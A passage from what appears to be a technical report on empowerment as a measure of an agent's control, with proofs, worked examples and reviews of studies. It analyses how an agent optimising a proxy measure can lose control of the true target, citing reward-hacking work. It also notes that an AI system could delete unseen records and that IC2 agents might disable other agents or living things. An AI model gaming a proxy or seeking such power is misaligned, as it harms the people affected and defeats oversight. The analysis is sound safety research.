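| *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* | Influence on the environment | The next state |
| *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* | Channel from actions to a future "observation state" | The visible part of a later state and an observation |
| Ruiz-Serra and colleagues | Potential influence | The whole sequence of states |
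| Abel and colleagues | Influence on the observable future | Observations over a chosen period |

A result for one of these outcomes may not hold for another. In a 2008 experiment by Klyubin and colleagues, an agent pushed a cart left or right with a pole hinged on top. The state consisted of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, but the outcome was only the pole's angle after ten pushes, sorted into 101 bins. An agent that chose each push to maximise its empowerment over this outcome balanced the pole, although nobody had given it that task.

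If the pole started at rest beyond a critical angle, the score was zero, because the pole would fall whatever the agent did. But the agent's pushes would still move the cart, so with all four variables as the outcome, the score would stay above zero even after the pole had fallen. The agent might still have balanced the pole in that version, since an upright pole probably offers more possible futures there too. But the score dropped steeply to zero because the experimenters measured the angle and ignored the cart, so their choice of sensor helped define the task.

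### The sensor as a choice of what matters

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that the outcome might cover only part of the world, either because the agent's sensors are limited or because the agent chooses to consider only some of their data. In one version, the agent uses all its sensors to work out where it is starting from but counts only its final location as the outcome. Salge and colleagues suggest using the same method to steer behaviour. For example, a designer could get an agent to concentrate on moving around by calculating its empowerment with a location sensor alone.

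*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* describes its sensor matrix C as selecting the parts of the future state that the agent "seeks to control". In the original 2005 definition, the sensor represented what an agent could perceive. Here it can represent what the agent or its designer cares about, so C may leave out something the agent perceives. This brings the outcome variable closer to a target variable, but only if the designer has picked the right parts of the state.

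The same paper compares its results with an earlier simulation by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents tried to maximise the number of different views they could reach. Those agents formed a cohesive flock that moved in one direction. The 125 agents in the newer simulation, each maximising its own empowerment, split into two bands heading opposite ways. The paper presents this difference as a sign that the precise choice of sensor matters. But the two simulations also calculated their scores differently, so the sensor may not account for the whole difference.

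Csaky uses separate names to avoid the ambiguity. "Observation empowerment" and "state empowerment" have the same meanings as in this report, and "interface empowerment" is control over the parts of the world through which information reaches the agent. Csaky also distinguishes changes to an observation caused by changes in the environment from those the agent makes by writing directly to its own observation register. Changes of the second kind carry little information about the world.

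### Empowerment without a latent state

Abel and colleagues define the measure using only the actions and observations that pass between agent and environment. An agent is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions and observations, and an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation. The definitions include no latent state. Two environments that respond to every history with the same probabilities are therefore the same environment, so a grid with a box that the agent can push but not sense is identical to an empty grid.

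This makes agent and environment symmetrical, since each receives one kind of signal and sends the other. Abel and colleagues use the symmetry to define plasticity, how much an agent's observations influence its actions. They measure it with the same directed information they use for empowerment, but in the opposite direction. They prove that an agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity, and that the agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment.

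The paper's example is a game of poker in which each player's actions are the other's observations. Alice's empowerment then equals Bob's plasticity. If she has more chips, she can make a wider range of bets, and Bob has more to react to. The proof relies on measuring only the signals that pass between the players. If Alice could also change something that Bob never observes, a measure of her influence over the full state would include it, but Bob's plasticity would not.

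Abel and colleagues also show that an agent cannot have maximum empowerment and maximum plasticity over the same period. By the conservation law in Section 2, the two directions of influence add up to the mutual information between actions and observations. This sum has an upper limit that depends on the length of the period and the number of possible signals, so one can reach the limit only if the other is zero.

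They illustrate the conflict with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. The mouse sees only the light in its own room. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a random process controls the light. The lever becomes more reliable from room to room, until the mouse has full control in the rightmost room. The mouse is most empowered on the right, where it learns nothing new from the light, and has no influence on the left, where the light gives it the most new information to respond to. The conflict can ease over time, because the mouse could spend a while learning on the left and then move right.

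Considering only signals also has odd consequences for plasticity. In this model, a deterministic environment always gives an agent zero plasticity, because its observations could not have been different, given what the agent did. Someone reading a book with a fixed text therefore has zero plasticity, even though they may learn a great deal. So does a student who remembers a lecture but behaves exactly as before. Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that measures the effect of observations on an agent's memory or policy instead of its actions. This change inside the agent would correspond to replacing observations with the latent state of the world when measuring empowerment.

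### Reasons for choosing each outcome

The main advantage of stopping at the sensors is that an agent can estimate the score from its own actions and readings, without anyone outside deciding what its sensor states mean. Klyubin and colleagues consider this the measure's greatest strength. It matters most for their biological hypothesis, because an animal cannot be guided by effects that never reach it.

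Observation empowerment can also help determine which sensors an agent should have. If sensing uses resources and an animal lives in complete darkness, selection for empowerment would favour losing its eyes. In a 2005 simulation, an evolutionary search designed sensors for an agent on a grid with a signal source at the centre. Near the source, the best sensors reported roughly where the source was, and their 4-step observation empowerment reached 4.32 bits, the maximum for a sensor with 20 possible readings. Far away, the best sensors reported only the source's direction, and the score fell as low as 2.81 bits. The agent could reach 41 cells in four steps from any starting point, so empowerment over its true position would have been 5.36 bits with any sensor or none. Selection for state empowerment would therefore not have favoured one sensor over another. Observation empowerment is useful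 here because it depends on the agent's sensors, but that dependence would also reward an agent for altering them.

Salge and colleagues add that an agent can sense too much. If an agent sensed every action it had ever taken, it could tell all its action sequences apart, and every situation would have the same maximum empowerment. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because all-knowing and all-powerful agents would have no reason to prefer one situation to another. A complete description of the physical world might cause the same problem for state empowerment. Almost every action leaves some trace, such as a footprint or a little warmth, so turning a page with the left hand would always lead to a different state from turning it with the right.

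State empowerment takes the god's eye view that Klyubin and colleagues rejected, but it is the better choice for measuring how much an agent can affect other people. A factory owner who never looks downstream can still poison a river, and an AI system may be able to delete records that it will never read. Observation empowerment counts such effects only if they reach the agent's sensors within the horizon. A limit on an AI system's observation empowerment would therefore miss some of the power that worries alignment researchers.

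However, they can only approximate it. In a simulation, the programmer has a full list of the state variables. For a real person or machine, someone has to decide which variables to include and how finely to divide them, and that decision affects the score. The patient's empowerment can be higher in a model that includes the neurosurgeon's neuron than in one that stops at the patient's hands, even though the patient can do the same things in both.

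## How far control of observations and control of state can differ

An agent can control much of the world and still have no observation empowerment if its sensors miss every effect of its actions. If "state" means the full latent state, observation empowerment cannot exceed state empowerment, because an agent can affect its observations only by changing something in the world, even if that is just the sensor. Observation empowerment can exceed empowerment over a target variable, such as the fuel in a tank, because that variable is only part of the state.

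### The data-processing inequality

This limit on observation empowerment follows from the data-processing inequality, the standard result in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The later state is like a damaged letter, and the observation is like a photocopy of it. The photocopy may lose more words, but it cannot restore the missing ones.

Let A be the agent's action sequence, X the later full state and O the later observation. The chain rule for mutual information gives two ways to split the information that the actions carry about X and O together:

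I(A; X, O) = I(A; X) + I(A; O | X)

I(A; X, O) = I(A; O) + I(A; X | O)

The term I(A; O | X) is the information that the actions carry about the observation beyond what the state already reveals. If actions reach the observation only through the later state, this term is zero. The two lines then combine to give:

I(A; O) = I(A; X) − I(A; X | O)

The last term is the influence on the state that the sensor misses. It cannot be negative, so I(A; O) is at most I(A; X), however the agent chooses its actions. The observation empowerment is the value of I(A; O) under the distribution over actions that maximizes it. It is therefore no larger than I(A; X) under that same distribution, which is no larger than the state empowerment.

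Klyubin and colleagues built this condition into their original model, as the perception-action loop in Section 1 shows. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* adds the agent's belief about a hidden food source to the calculation, because the visible state doesn't include the food. Once the later visible state and that belief are known, the action sequence provides no further information about the observation.

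Without noise, the proof only requires counting. Csaky points out that each final state then produces exactly one observation, so an agent cannot reach more observations than states. The two scores are equal only if every reachable state produces a different observation.

A noisy sensor reduces the agent's influence over what it observes, and the minimum loss is known for simple sensors. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) gives (1 − 2δ)² as the largest fraction of the information that can survive a channel that carries one bit and flips it with probability δ. A sensor that misreports a lamp one time in ten therefore preserves at most 64% of the agent's influence over the lamp. With a perfect switch, the agent has one bit of empowerment over the lamp and 0.531 bits over the reading. If the switch also sets the lamp wrongly one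 time in ten, the agent has 0.531 bits over the lamp and 0.320 bits over the reading, just under the maximum of 0.340.

### Comparing like with like

The inequality can seem to fail if the two calculations make different assumptions, for example about the sensor's settings. Suppose an agent can point a camera at either of two pictures that nobody can change. It has one bit of control over its observation and none over the pictures. The camera's direction is also part of the world, so empowerment over the full state is one bit too. Csaky instead makes the comparison consistent by fixing the sensor settings in advance. The camera then shows the same picture whatever the agent does, and both scores are zero.

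If the outcome is the agent's later memory, the state must include that memory as well. An agent that remembers two yes-or-no choices has two bits of control over its memory, even if neither choice changes anything else.

The inequality also requires both scores to cover the same moments. In Section 2's long corridor, an agent has more control over five successive position readings than over its final position, but this does not contradict the inequality because the first score covers five moments and the second covers one. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), which defines empowerment over future states, notes that earlier studies also differ in what they count as behaviour and in how they sample the future state. Two published scores may therefore not be comparable even if both measure control over states.

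The two scores can also differ because the calculation starts from an observation instead of the state. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) works mainly with states, but for partly observed settings it replaces both the current and the future state with observations. The difference between the scores then reflects both what the later sensor misses and uncertainty about the starting state, which Section 5 discusses.

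Finally, both scores must come from the same model of the world. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, measure agency in a simulated maze by the capacity between actions and anticipated observations, and they vary it by changing the agent's internal model. The inequality holds within any one model, but it may not hold when one score comes from the agent's model and the other from the real world. If an agent's model wrongly connects a switch to a lamp, the agent will calculate one bit of observation empowerment even though its real influence is zero.

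### Control over part of the state

The observation and the target variable both depend on the full state, but neither has to depend on the other. The data-processing inequality therefore limits each of them without ranking one above the other:

observation empowerment ≤ state empowerment

target empowerment ≤ state empowerment

In the older car from Section 1, switching off the ignition drops the fuel needle to empty. Suppose the driver is parked far from any filling station, and the horizon is a few seconds. The driver has one bit of control over the needle and practically none over the amount of fuel, so if the target variable is the fuel, observation control exceeds target control by about one bit. But the full state also includes the ignition, the circuit and the needle, so the driver's state empowerment is at least one bit.

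An agent that controls its observations therefore always controls at least that much of the world, but what it controls may be a gauge, a screen or a file rather than the part anyone cares about. Using state empowerment as the score does not solve this, because state empowerment also includes control over the gauge. Control over observations can also exceed control over the target by any amount, as Csaky shows with a variable that the agent can set but that is irrelevant to the task (Section 7).

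Control engineers make a similar distinction. A system is output controllable if its inputs can bring the output to any chosen value. Those inputs may still not control the rest of the state, since many different states may produce the same output.

### A bound in both directions

In a working draft from May 2026, Csaky limits how far apart the two kinds of control can be. Let V be the target variable and W the observed quantity, and let C(V) and C(W) be the agent's empowerment over each. Then:

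−max H(W | V) ≤ C(V) − C(W) ≤ max H(V | W)

H(V | W) is the uncertainty that remains about the target V once the observed quantity W is known, and H(W | V) is the uncertainty that remains about W once V is known. Each maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions.

The proof starts from the same chain rule, with V and W in place of X and O:

I(A; V) − I(A; W) = I(A; V | W) − I(A; W | V)

Neither term on the right can be negative. The first cannot exceed H(V | W), because the actions cannot remove more uncertainty about V than W leaves. So I(A; V) is at most I(A; W) + H(V | W). When the distribution over actions maximizes I(A; V), that quantity equals C(V), while I(A; W) is at most C(W) and H(V | W) is at most its maximum over all action distributions. This gives the upper limit, and exchanging V and W gives the lower one.

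Csaky applies the bound with every random event fixed in advance, so that each action sequence has one result. The maximum of H(V | W) is then the base-2 logarithm of the largest number of values of V that can occur with a single value of W. In the example of the agent that starts beside a pushable box and has two steps (Section 3), V is the positions of the agent and the box, and W is the agent's position alone. At most two positions of the box can occur with each final position of the agent, so the difference is at most one bit. The actual difference is 4 − 3.70 = 0.30 bits. The bound is loose because most of the agent's final positions occur with only one position of the box.

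Noise can make the limit even looser. If the target is a coin toss that the agent cannot influence and the sensor always gives the same reading, H(V | W) is one bit, although the agent has no control over either variable. If a sensor misreports a lamp one time in ten, the lower limit would allow observation empowerment to exceed empowerment over the lamp by 0.469 bits, but the data-processing inequality rules out any excess because the sensor's errors do not depend on the actions.

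### The valve and the lamp

The scores for control over observations and control over a target variable can be equal even when the things controlled are unrelated. Suppose an agent has one switch that opens or closes a valve and another that turns a lamp on or off. The valve is the target variable, but the agent's sensor detects only the lamp. Each switch represents one bit of the agent's action and works perfectly, so both scores are one bit.

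The agent has one bit of empowerment over the valve and one bit over its observation, so the difference is zero. But if the agent sets the two switches independently, the lamp carries no information about the valve, which is still equally likely to be open or closed when the lamp is on. Both uncertainties in Csaky's bound are therefore one bit, and the bound allows any difference from −1 to 1 bit.

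The next table adds three variations. In the last one, a single switch controls both devices, so the lamp is on exactly when the valve is open.

| Arrangement | Valve | Lamp (observation) | Valve and lamp (full state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate switches, both working | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Valve jammed | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Lamp burnt out | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One switch for both | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

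Jamming the valve removes all the agent's control over the target but leaves its observation empowerment unchanged, so a designer who tracked only observation empowerment would not notice the fault. If a single switch operates both the valve and the lamp, their separate scores are the same as with two working switches, but the lamp now shows whether the valve is open.

The score for valve and lamp together distinguishes these two arrangements. With separate switches, the agent can produce four combinations but only two observations, so neither observation shows the valve's position. With one switch, it can produce only two combinations, one for each observation. In any world without noise, if the agent has no more control over the target and observation together than over the observation alone, every reachable observation reveals the target's state. Making this comparison requires measuring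 the target, at least during testing, which the agent's own sensor cannot do.

### When two measures choose different options

A designer might use observation empowerment as a stand-in for control over a target because the agent can calculate it from its own sensors. It then matters which option the agent will choose. Suppose an agent can go to one of three workstations in a factory. Each has switches for lamps and switches for valves, all independent and reliable. The agent again sees only the lamps, and the designer cares only about the valves. Each switch adds one bit, so the number of lamp switches at a workstation gives the agent's observation empowerment there, and the number of valve switches gives its empowerment over the target.

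| Workstation | Lamps (observation) | Valves (target) | Lamps and valves (full state) | Lamps minus valves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits | 0 |
| East | 1 bit | 3 bits | 4 bits | −2 |
| South | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 |

The two measures agree exactly at the north workstation, but an agent that maximises observation empowerment will go to the south workstation, where it controls no valves. The east workstation would have given it three bits of control over the target, so its regret, the shortfall from the best available option, is three bits. A designer who tested the agent only at the north workstation might wrongly conclude that observation empowerment was a good substitute for control over valves.

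Csaky's regret-transfer theorem limits how much an agent can lose on one measure by optimising the other. The difference between the two measures varies across options, and Ω is its maximum minus its minimum. If the agent's choice is within η of the best score on the measure it optimises, its regret on the other is at most η + Ω. In the table, the differences run from −2 to 3 bits, so an agent that exactly maximises observation empowerment loses at most five bits of state empowerment.

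The proof needs one line of algebra. Let J₁ be the measure that the agent maximises and J₂ the one that matters, and write D for J₁ − J₂. If the agent chooses option u and the best option by J₂ is v, then:

J₂(v) − J₂(u) = [J₁(v) − J₁(u)] + [D(u) − D(v)]

The first bracket is at most η, because u is within η of the best score on J₁. The second is at most Ω, because no two differences are more than Ω apart.

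A constant difference between the measures therefore does not affect the agent's choice. If every workstation had four more lamps, the two measures would differ by at least two bits everywhere, but Ω would still be five and the agent would still go south. If the measures never differ by more than ε in either direction, Ω is at most 2ε. Csaky's two-sided bound can supply such an ε and so show that the measures agree, but only if the bound is small at every option. A wide bound does not show that they disagree. At the north workstation, the bound allows any difference from −2 to 2 bits, although the true difference is zero.

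The theorem gives the tightest limit possible from η and Ω alone. Suppose the east workstation had three lamps instead of one. The differences would run from 0 to 3, and the east and south workstations would tie on observation empowerment. An agent that broke the tie by going south would lose three bits, the most the theorem allows.

Maximising state empowerment would be safer in this factory but not fully reliable. The north and east workstations tie at four bits because the full state includes the lamps, which the designer doesn't care about. The agent might therefore go north and lose one bit of control over the valves.

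### How much agreement is enough

Some disagreements are more harmful than others. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an earlier bound that treats overestimates and underestimates separately. When the agent maximises the stand-in exactly, the bound on its regret is the best score on the true measure, minus the best score on the stand-in, plus the largest overestimate at any option. For the three workstations this is 3 − 3 + 3 = 3 bits, which equals the actual regret. With exact maximisation, this bound is never higher than Csaky's.

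Underestimating a good option does little harm if another good option is scored accurately. But a single large overestimate may be enough to make the agent choose a bad one, as at the south workstation. Buckman and colleagues studied programs that learn from a fixed set of recorded data, and they expect this kind of error to be common. Most possible policies are bad and the data contain little information about most of them, so a program that picks the highest estimate will probably pick a bad policy that it has overestimated. Buckman and colleagues recommend lowering each option's score more when the score is more uncertain.

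*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter test. It calls two reward functions hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values all three equally. If the robot's reward function counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order to the owner. If it counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would rather have the other two cleaned.

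Two measures that rank individual options in the same order can still rank mixtures of those options differently. Suppose three workstations have 0, 1 and 2 lamps, and 0, 3 and 4 valves, so both counts put them in the same order. An agent that spends 60% of its time at the last and 40% at the first averages 1.2 lamps and 2.4 valves. Staying at the middle one gives 1 lamp and 3 valves, which is worse by lamps but better by valves. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may include any amount of randomness, such reversals always exist unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This would apply to observation empowerment used as a reward. However, their test counts a reversal of any size, whereas a regret bound also shows how much an agent could lose.

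An agent that maximises observation empowerment can lose control of the state even when the two measures agree closely on average. If 99 workstations are like the north one and one is like the south one, the average difference between the measures is only 0.03 bits, but the agent goes to the one like the south and loses two bits of state empowerment. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. A small enough average error guarantees low regret, but for any fixed level of error there are realistic sets of data on which a learned reward stays within that level and still leads to a policy with high regret. This happens mainly because optimisation takes the agent away from the situations in which the reward was tested. Penalising the agent for departing from its earlier behaviour does not always prevent it.

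Whether an agent finds the exception also depends on how it searches. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy-gradient training, which gradually makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. If two rewards differ only on outputs that are very unlikely at the start, training on either one gives nearly the same policy, because the probability of a rare output grows slowly. An agent trained this way might never discover the south workstation. The one-step method in Section 2 gives less protection against such exceptions, because the agent calculates the score of every state it could move to next, however rarely it has visited that state.

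*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a bound that helps to decide where to test a stand-in reward. The bound applies to training that penalises departures from the original model. It depends on how much the stand-in's error varies over the cases people have checked, so a constant error again does no harm. It also depends on how well those cases cover the behaviour that the stand-in and the true reward would each produce, and everything in between. By this standard, a designer who wants to rely on observation empowerment should compare it with control over the target both in the states the agent visits before training and in those a maximiser would seek out.

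## Acting when the starting state is unknown

The calculations in Section 2 assume a known starting state. An agent with limited sensors often has to act without knowing it, and its empowerment then depends partly on what it has found out beforehand. Salge and colleagues distinguish three versions of the score:

- **State-dependent empowerment** takes one particular starting state as known. Averaging it over all starting states, weighted by their probabilities, gives the score of an agent that always knows the full state.
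- **Context-dependent empowerment** takes as known only a context K, the information the agent has before it acts. Each context gets its own score, and the result is again a weighted average.
- **Context-free empowerment** assumes no knowledge. It merges the tables for all the starting states into one average table and takes the capacity of that.

The faulty lamp from Section 2 can illustrate the difference. The "off" setting always left it dark and "on" lit it half the time, which gave 0.322 bits. Now suppose that chance only determines which hotel room a guest gets. Half the rooms have a working switch, and the other half have a disconnected switch and a dark lamp. A guest who doesn't know which kind of room they are in has the same 0.322 bits, which is the context-free score. A guest who always knows has one bit in the rooms with a working switch and none in the others, an average of 0.5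 bits.

The three scores always come in the same order:

context-free ≤ context-dependent ≤ full-state average

To see why, suppose first that the agent picks its action A without regard to the context K. With O as the later observation, the chain rule from Section 4 gives:

I(A; O) ≤ I(A; O, K) = I(A; K) + I(A; O | K) = I(A; O | K)

The first step holds because a second reading cannot remove information, and I(A; K) is zero because the action doesn't depend on the context. An agent that knows K can also pick the best mix of actions for each context, which can only raise the score further. The same argument within each context, with the starting state in place of K, gives the second inequality. Klyubin and colleagues justify the first inequality more briefly by noting that an agent can always ignore what it knows.

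The order holds only for averages. A guest who learns that the switch is disconnected goes from 0.322 bits to zero.

### What an agent can use as context

The best possible context is the full state of the world. Klyubin and colleagues call this "objective" information, in contrast to "subjective" information, which comes from the agent's own sensors. The agent's history of actions and sensor readings limits what it can know about the present state. Because that history soon becomes too long to use directly, they propose a context automaton, a small machine that takes in each action and reading and keeps only a summary. The agent looks for the automaton that raises context-dependent empowerment furthest above the context-free score, which it can estimate without outside help. They tried this on AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and the resulting automaton could detect whether a book was in front of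 the robot.

A useful context may be much smaller than the full state. Salge and colleagues define an optimal context as the one with the lowest entropy that gives the same average empowerment as the full state. In the hotel example, the optimal context is the condition of the switch, which takes one bit to describe, however much else there is to know about the room.

Context-dependent empowerment also differs between the novice and the engineer in Section 1, because only the engineer's context includes what each lever does. Chen and Prokopenko point out that an agent that uses empowerment to choose its actions needs a context-dependent version of the score, because the context-free score is the same in every situation.

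### A switch with unknown wiring

In Section 2, a coin toss decided whether a lamp's switch worked normally or in reverse. Now suppose the toss took place when an electrician wired the switch, before the agent arrived. Let A be 1 if the agent sets the switch to "on" and 0 if the agent sets it to "off", and let K be 1 if the wiring is reversed and 0 if it is normal. The lamp's state is A xor K, so it is lit when exactly one of A and K is 1.

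As before, the agent's empowerment over the lamp is zero if it doesn't know K and one bit if it learns K first.

In a third case, the agent learns K only after setting the switch, and the outcome includes both the lamp L and the wiring:

I(A; L, K) = I(A; K) + I(A; L | K) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit

| When the agent learns the wiring | Outcome variable | Score | Chance of getting the lamp state it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
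| Never | Lamp | 0 bits | 50% |
| Before acting | Lamp | 1 bit | 100% |
| After acting | Lamp and wiring | 1 bit | 50% |

In the last case, the agent could control only whether the lamp and the wiring matched. Anyone who sees both can therefore work out how it set the switch. But the agent could not control whether the lamp lit, because it could not know which setting would light it.

With ten such lamps, each with its own coin toss, the trace is ten bits, but the agent's chance of producing a particular pattern of lights is still 1 in 1,024, no better than if it had set the switches at random.

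This affects state empowerment in particular, because the later latent state includes the wiring. An agent that knows nothing about the wiring therefore has one bit of context-free empowerment over the full state and none over the lamp. A high score for the full state means that the agent's actions affect the world, but not necessarily that the agent could have chosen the effect.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure how far a controller can reduce the uncertainty about a system's state, which is closer to steering. They prove that each bit of information a controller gathers about the system lets it remove at most one more bit of that uncertainty than it could without feedback. If the agent learns the wiring of six of the ten lamps, it can set those six correctly, but four bits of uncertainty remain, so its chance of getting the whole pattern right is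 1 in 16.

An agent can do some steering without any information about its starting state. In a corridor three cells long, an agent that moves left twice ends at the left wall wherever it started. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* explains that steering fails in other cases because a controller that acts independently of the starting state cannot reliably select the control that will take that state to the target. This is a problem for the switch, where the correct setting depends on the wiring, but not for the corridor, where moving left works from every cell.

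Acting can also supply the missing context. Suppose the agent is at one end of the corridor but doesn't know which. Its one-step empowerment over its position is 0.58 bits. After two moves left, it must be at the left end, where its one-step empowerment is one bit.

### Calculating the score from beliefs

Between knowing the wiring and knowing nothing about it, an agent may have a belief, a probability for each possible hidden state. If it believes that the wiring is reversed with probability b, its empowerment over the lamp is one bit minus the entropy of a coin with that bias:

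| Belief that the wiring is reversed | Empowerment over the lamp |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 25% or 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 10% or 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 0% or 100% | 1 bit |

If an agent has a clue that is right nine times in ten, it will end up in the third row whatever the clue indicates, so its context-dependent empowerment is 0.53 bits. This is between the context-free empowerment of zero bits and the full-state average of one bit.

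The agent's confidence may be misplaced, as with any score calculated from its own model. An agent that is certain the wiring is normal when it is reversed will also calculate one bit, but every action will have the opposite of the effect the agent expects.

Beliefs can give an agent that maximises empowerment a reason to investigate. If the agent can use a tester that reveals the wiring, doing so will make the next state's score one bit instead of zero, so the one-move lookahead in Section 2 would choose the tester. The lookahead would give the agent no reason to look up the lamp's maker, because knowing the maker wouldn't improve the agent's control.

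*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* extends the calculation to several steps. In this 2026 paper, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote split the world into a visible state and a hidden one, and calculate empowerment for each combination of visible state and belief:

1. List every possible sequence of n actions.
2. For each sequence, work out how the visible state and the belief would change, without using any observations along the way.
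3. Calculate the probability of each final visible state and observation.
4. Run the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm on the resulting table.

Rounding beliefs to steps of 0.1 keeps the number of combinations manageable. The score is open-loop because the second step leaves out intermediate observations.

### Two hidden food sources

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. At each step, a full source had a 20% chance of emptying and an empty one had a 20% chance of refilling. The agent could tell whether a source was full only by standing on it, because readings from anywhere else were right only half the time. It lost one unit of energy per step, gained 15 when it found food, could store at most 30, and could no longer move once its energy reached zero.

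The empowerment agent, with a five-step horizon, went to one food source and explored only a little around it. The outcome included the agent's energy as well as its position, so two routes to the same cell could count as different if only one of them passed through the food. Position alone would have favoured the centre of the grid, from which the agent could reach all 25 cells in five steps, compared with 19 from a corner.

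The study compared this agent with two others. One followed the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to keep its future actions and states as varied as possible. The other used active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent seeks states it prefers and observations that reduce its uncertainty. The active inference agent's only preference was to avoid running out of energy.

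The maximum-occupancy agent visited both food sources in 94% of its runs and travelled between them 13.3 times per thousand steps. It moved more randomly when it had plenty of energy and headed more directly for food when its energy was below about half. The active-inference agent's behaviour depended on a setting for how strictly it followed its best option. At the strictest setting, it spent 99.8% of its time on a single source and survived for an average of 4,883 steps, about nine times as long as at the loosest. At the setting where it lived about as long as the maximum-occupancy agent, it made only 3.8 trips between sources per thousand steps.

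Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that empowerment is qualitatively similar to active inference, because both agents settled near one source. The agents' different horizons make this comparison hard to interpret. The two sources are eight steps apart, so the empowerment agent's five-step horizon was too short to cover the trip between them. The other two agents discounted the future, with an effective horizon of about 100 steps. A ten-step horizon would have covered the trip, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did not test one because of the computation required. The empowerment agent may therefore have stayed near one source because it couldn't plan far enough ahead, rather than because that source gave it the most control.

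The paper reports similar results for a second version, in which a visit could deplete the food. But with the listed values, a full source has the same 20% chance of emptying whether or not the agent is there, so the second version adds little evidence unless the list contains an error.

### Rewarding an agent for knowing and stabilising the world

An agent that doesn't know the state of the world can look for the missing information, and can also stop the world from changing so that the information stays correct. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces an objective that rewards both.

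They illustrate it with an agent outdoors and a goat that wanders in and out of view. To make its next observation predictable, the agent can look away from the goat. To be certain where the goat is, it has to find the goat and keep watching it. To keep the goat's position both known and unchanging, it has to find the goat and fence it in.

The agent sees only camera images, from which a neural network learns a model of the hidden state. At each moment the model supplies a belief q about that state, and the agent also keeps q̄, the average of its beliefs so far in the episode. The reward, called IC2, is:

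IC2 = −KL(q ‖ q̄) = Σ q(z) × log₂ [q̄(z) / q(z)]

The sum runs over the possible hidden states z. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, so the reward is highest when the current belief matches the average. Rhinehart and colleagues compared this reward with several others. Information gain measures how much an observation adds to what the agent could have predicted. Niche creation, the average of log₂ q̄(z) under the current belief, favours states that the agent has often believed itself to be in. The table gives the long-run reward per step, in bits, for a particle that can be in any of four places.

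| Situation | Information gain | Niche creation | Both added | IC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The particle has stopped and the agent knows where | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The particle jumps at random and the agent watches | 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| The particle jumps at random and the agent never looks | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Information gain is highest when the agent watches a particle and leaves it free to move. IC2 penalises this, but an agent whose belief stays equally vague gets the same reward as one that has stopped the particle, because neither agent's belief ever changes.

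The trained agents did not settle for ignorance, perhaps because every chance sighting of a moving object changed their beliefs and cost them reward. Rhinehart and colleagues tested them in three kinds of simulated world, without any external reward:

- In TwoRoom, one room was empty and the other contained moving particles. The agent saw only a small area around itself and could permanently stop any particle in view.
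- In a scene from the video game Doom, the agent stood in the middle of an arena and could turn and shoot at approaching monsters.
- In a 3D room, the agent could freeze a bouncing box or trap it against a wall.

IC2 agents found and stopped the particles, shot the monsters and froze the box, and they approached expert level in several tests. Agents rewarded only for information gain found the moving objects and watched them without interfering. Agents rewarded for both information gain and niche creation also achieved a high degree of control, but in the 3D room they tended to trap the box against a wall, where it kept bouncing, instead of freezing it. This fits the table, where the two rewards have the same sum for a stopped particle as for a moving one that the agent is observing.

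An agent trained to minimise surprise in its observations often hid in the empty room. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues had earlier argued that keeping observations predictable also limits uncertainty about the hidden states behind them. Rhinehart and colleagues reply that their proof assumes a one-to-one match between states and observations, which fails for any agent that cannot see everything around it.

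They also trained an agent on an estimate of its empowerment, calculated from the current image. The agent did not control the moving objects in any of the tests, although in TwoRoom and the 3D room it looked at them somewhat more often than an agent acting at random. They say the results differ because empowerment measures possible control over observations, while their objective concerns control over the state of the world.

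However, the two objectives also differ in what they reward, since empowerment favours having options and IC2 favours a world that stays the same. Stopping a particle in TwoRoom is permanent, so afterwards the agent can no longer choose when and where to stop it. An agent that maximised state empowerment with perfect knowledge might therefore stay close to a moving particle without stopping it. The experiment shows that one empowerment method failed to produce this kind of control, but not that measuring at the sensors caused the failure.

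A stable world is also weak evidence that an agent controls it. A stone in a sealed room stays where it is without anyone's help, so stability shows an agent's influence only where things would otherwise have changed.

Rhinehart and colleagues warn that their objective could be harmful outside a simulation. Several robots with this goal in the same place would probably learn to trap or disable one another, because each is a source of uncertainty for the others. Such an agent might also learn to trap or destroy living things around it, unless it expected cooperation to make the future more predictable.

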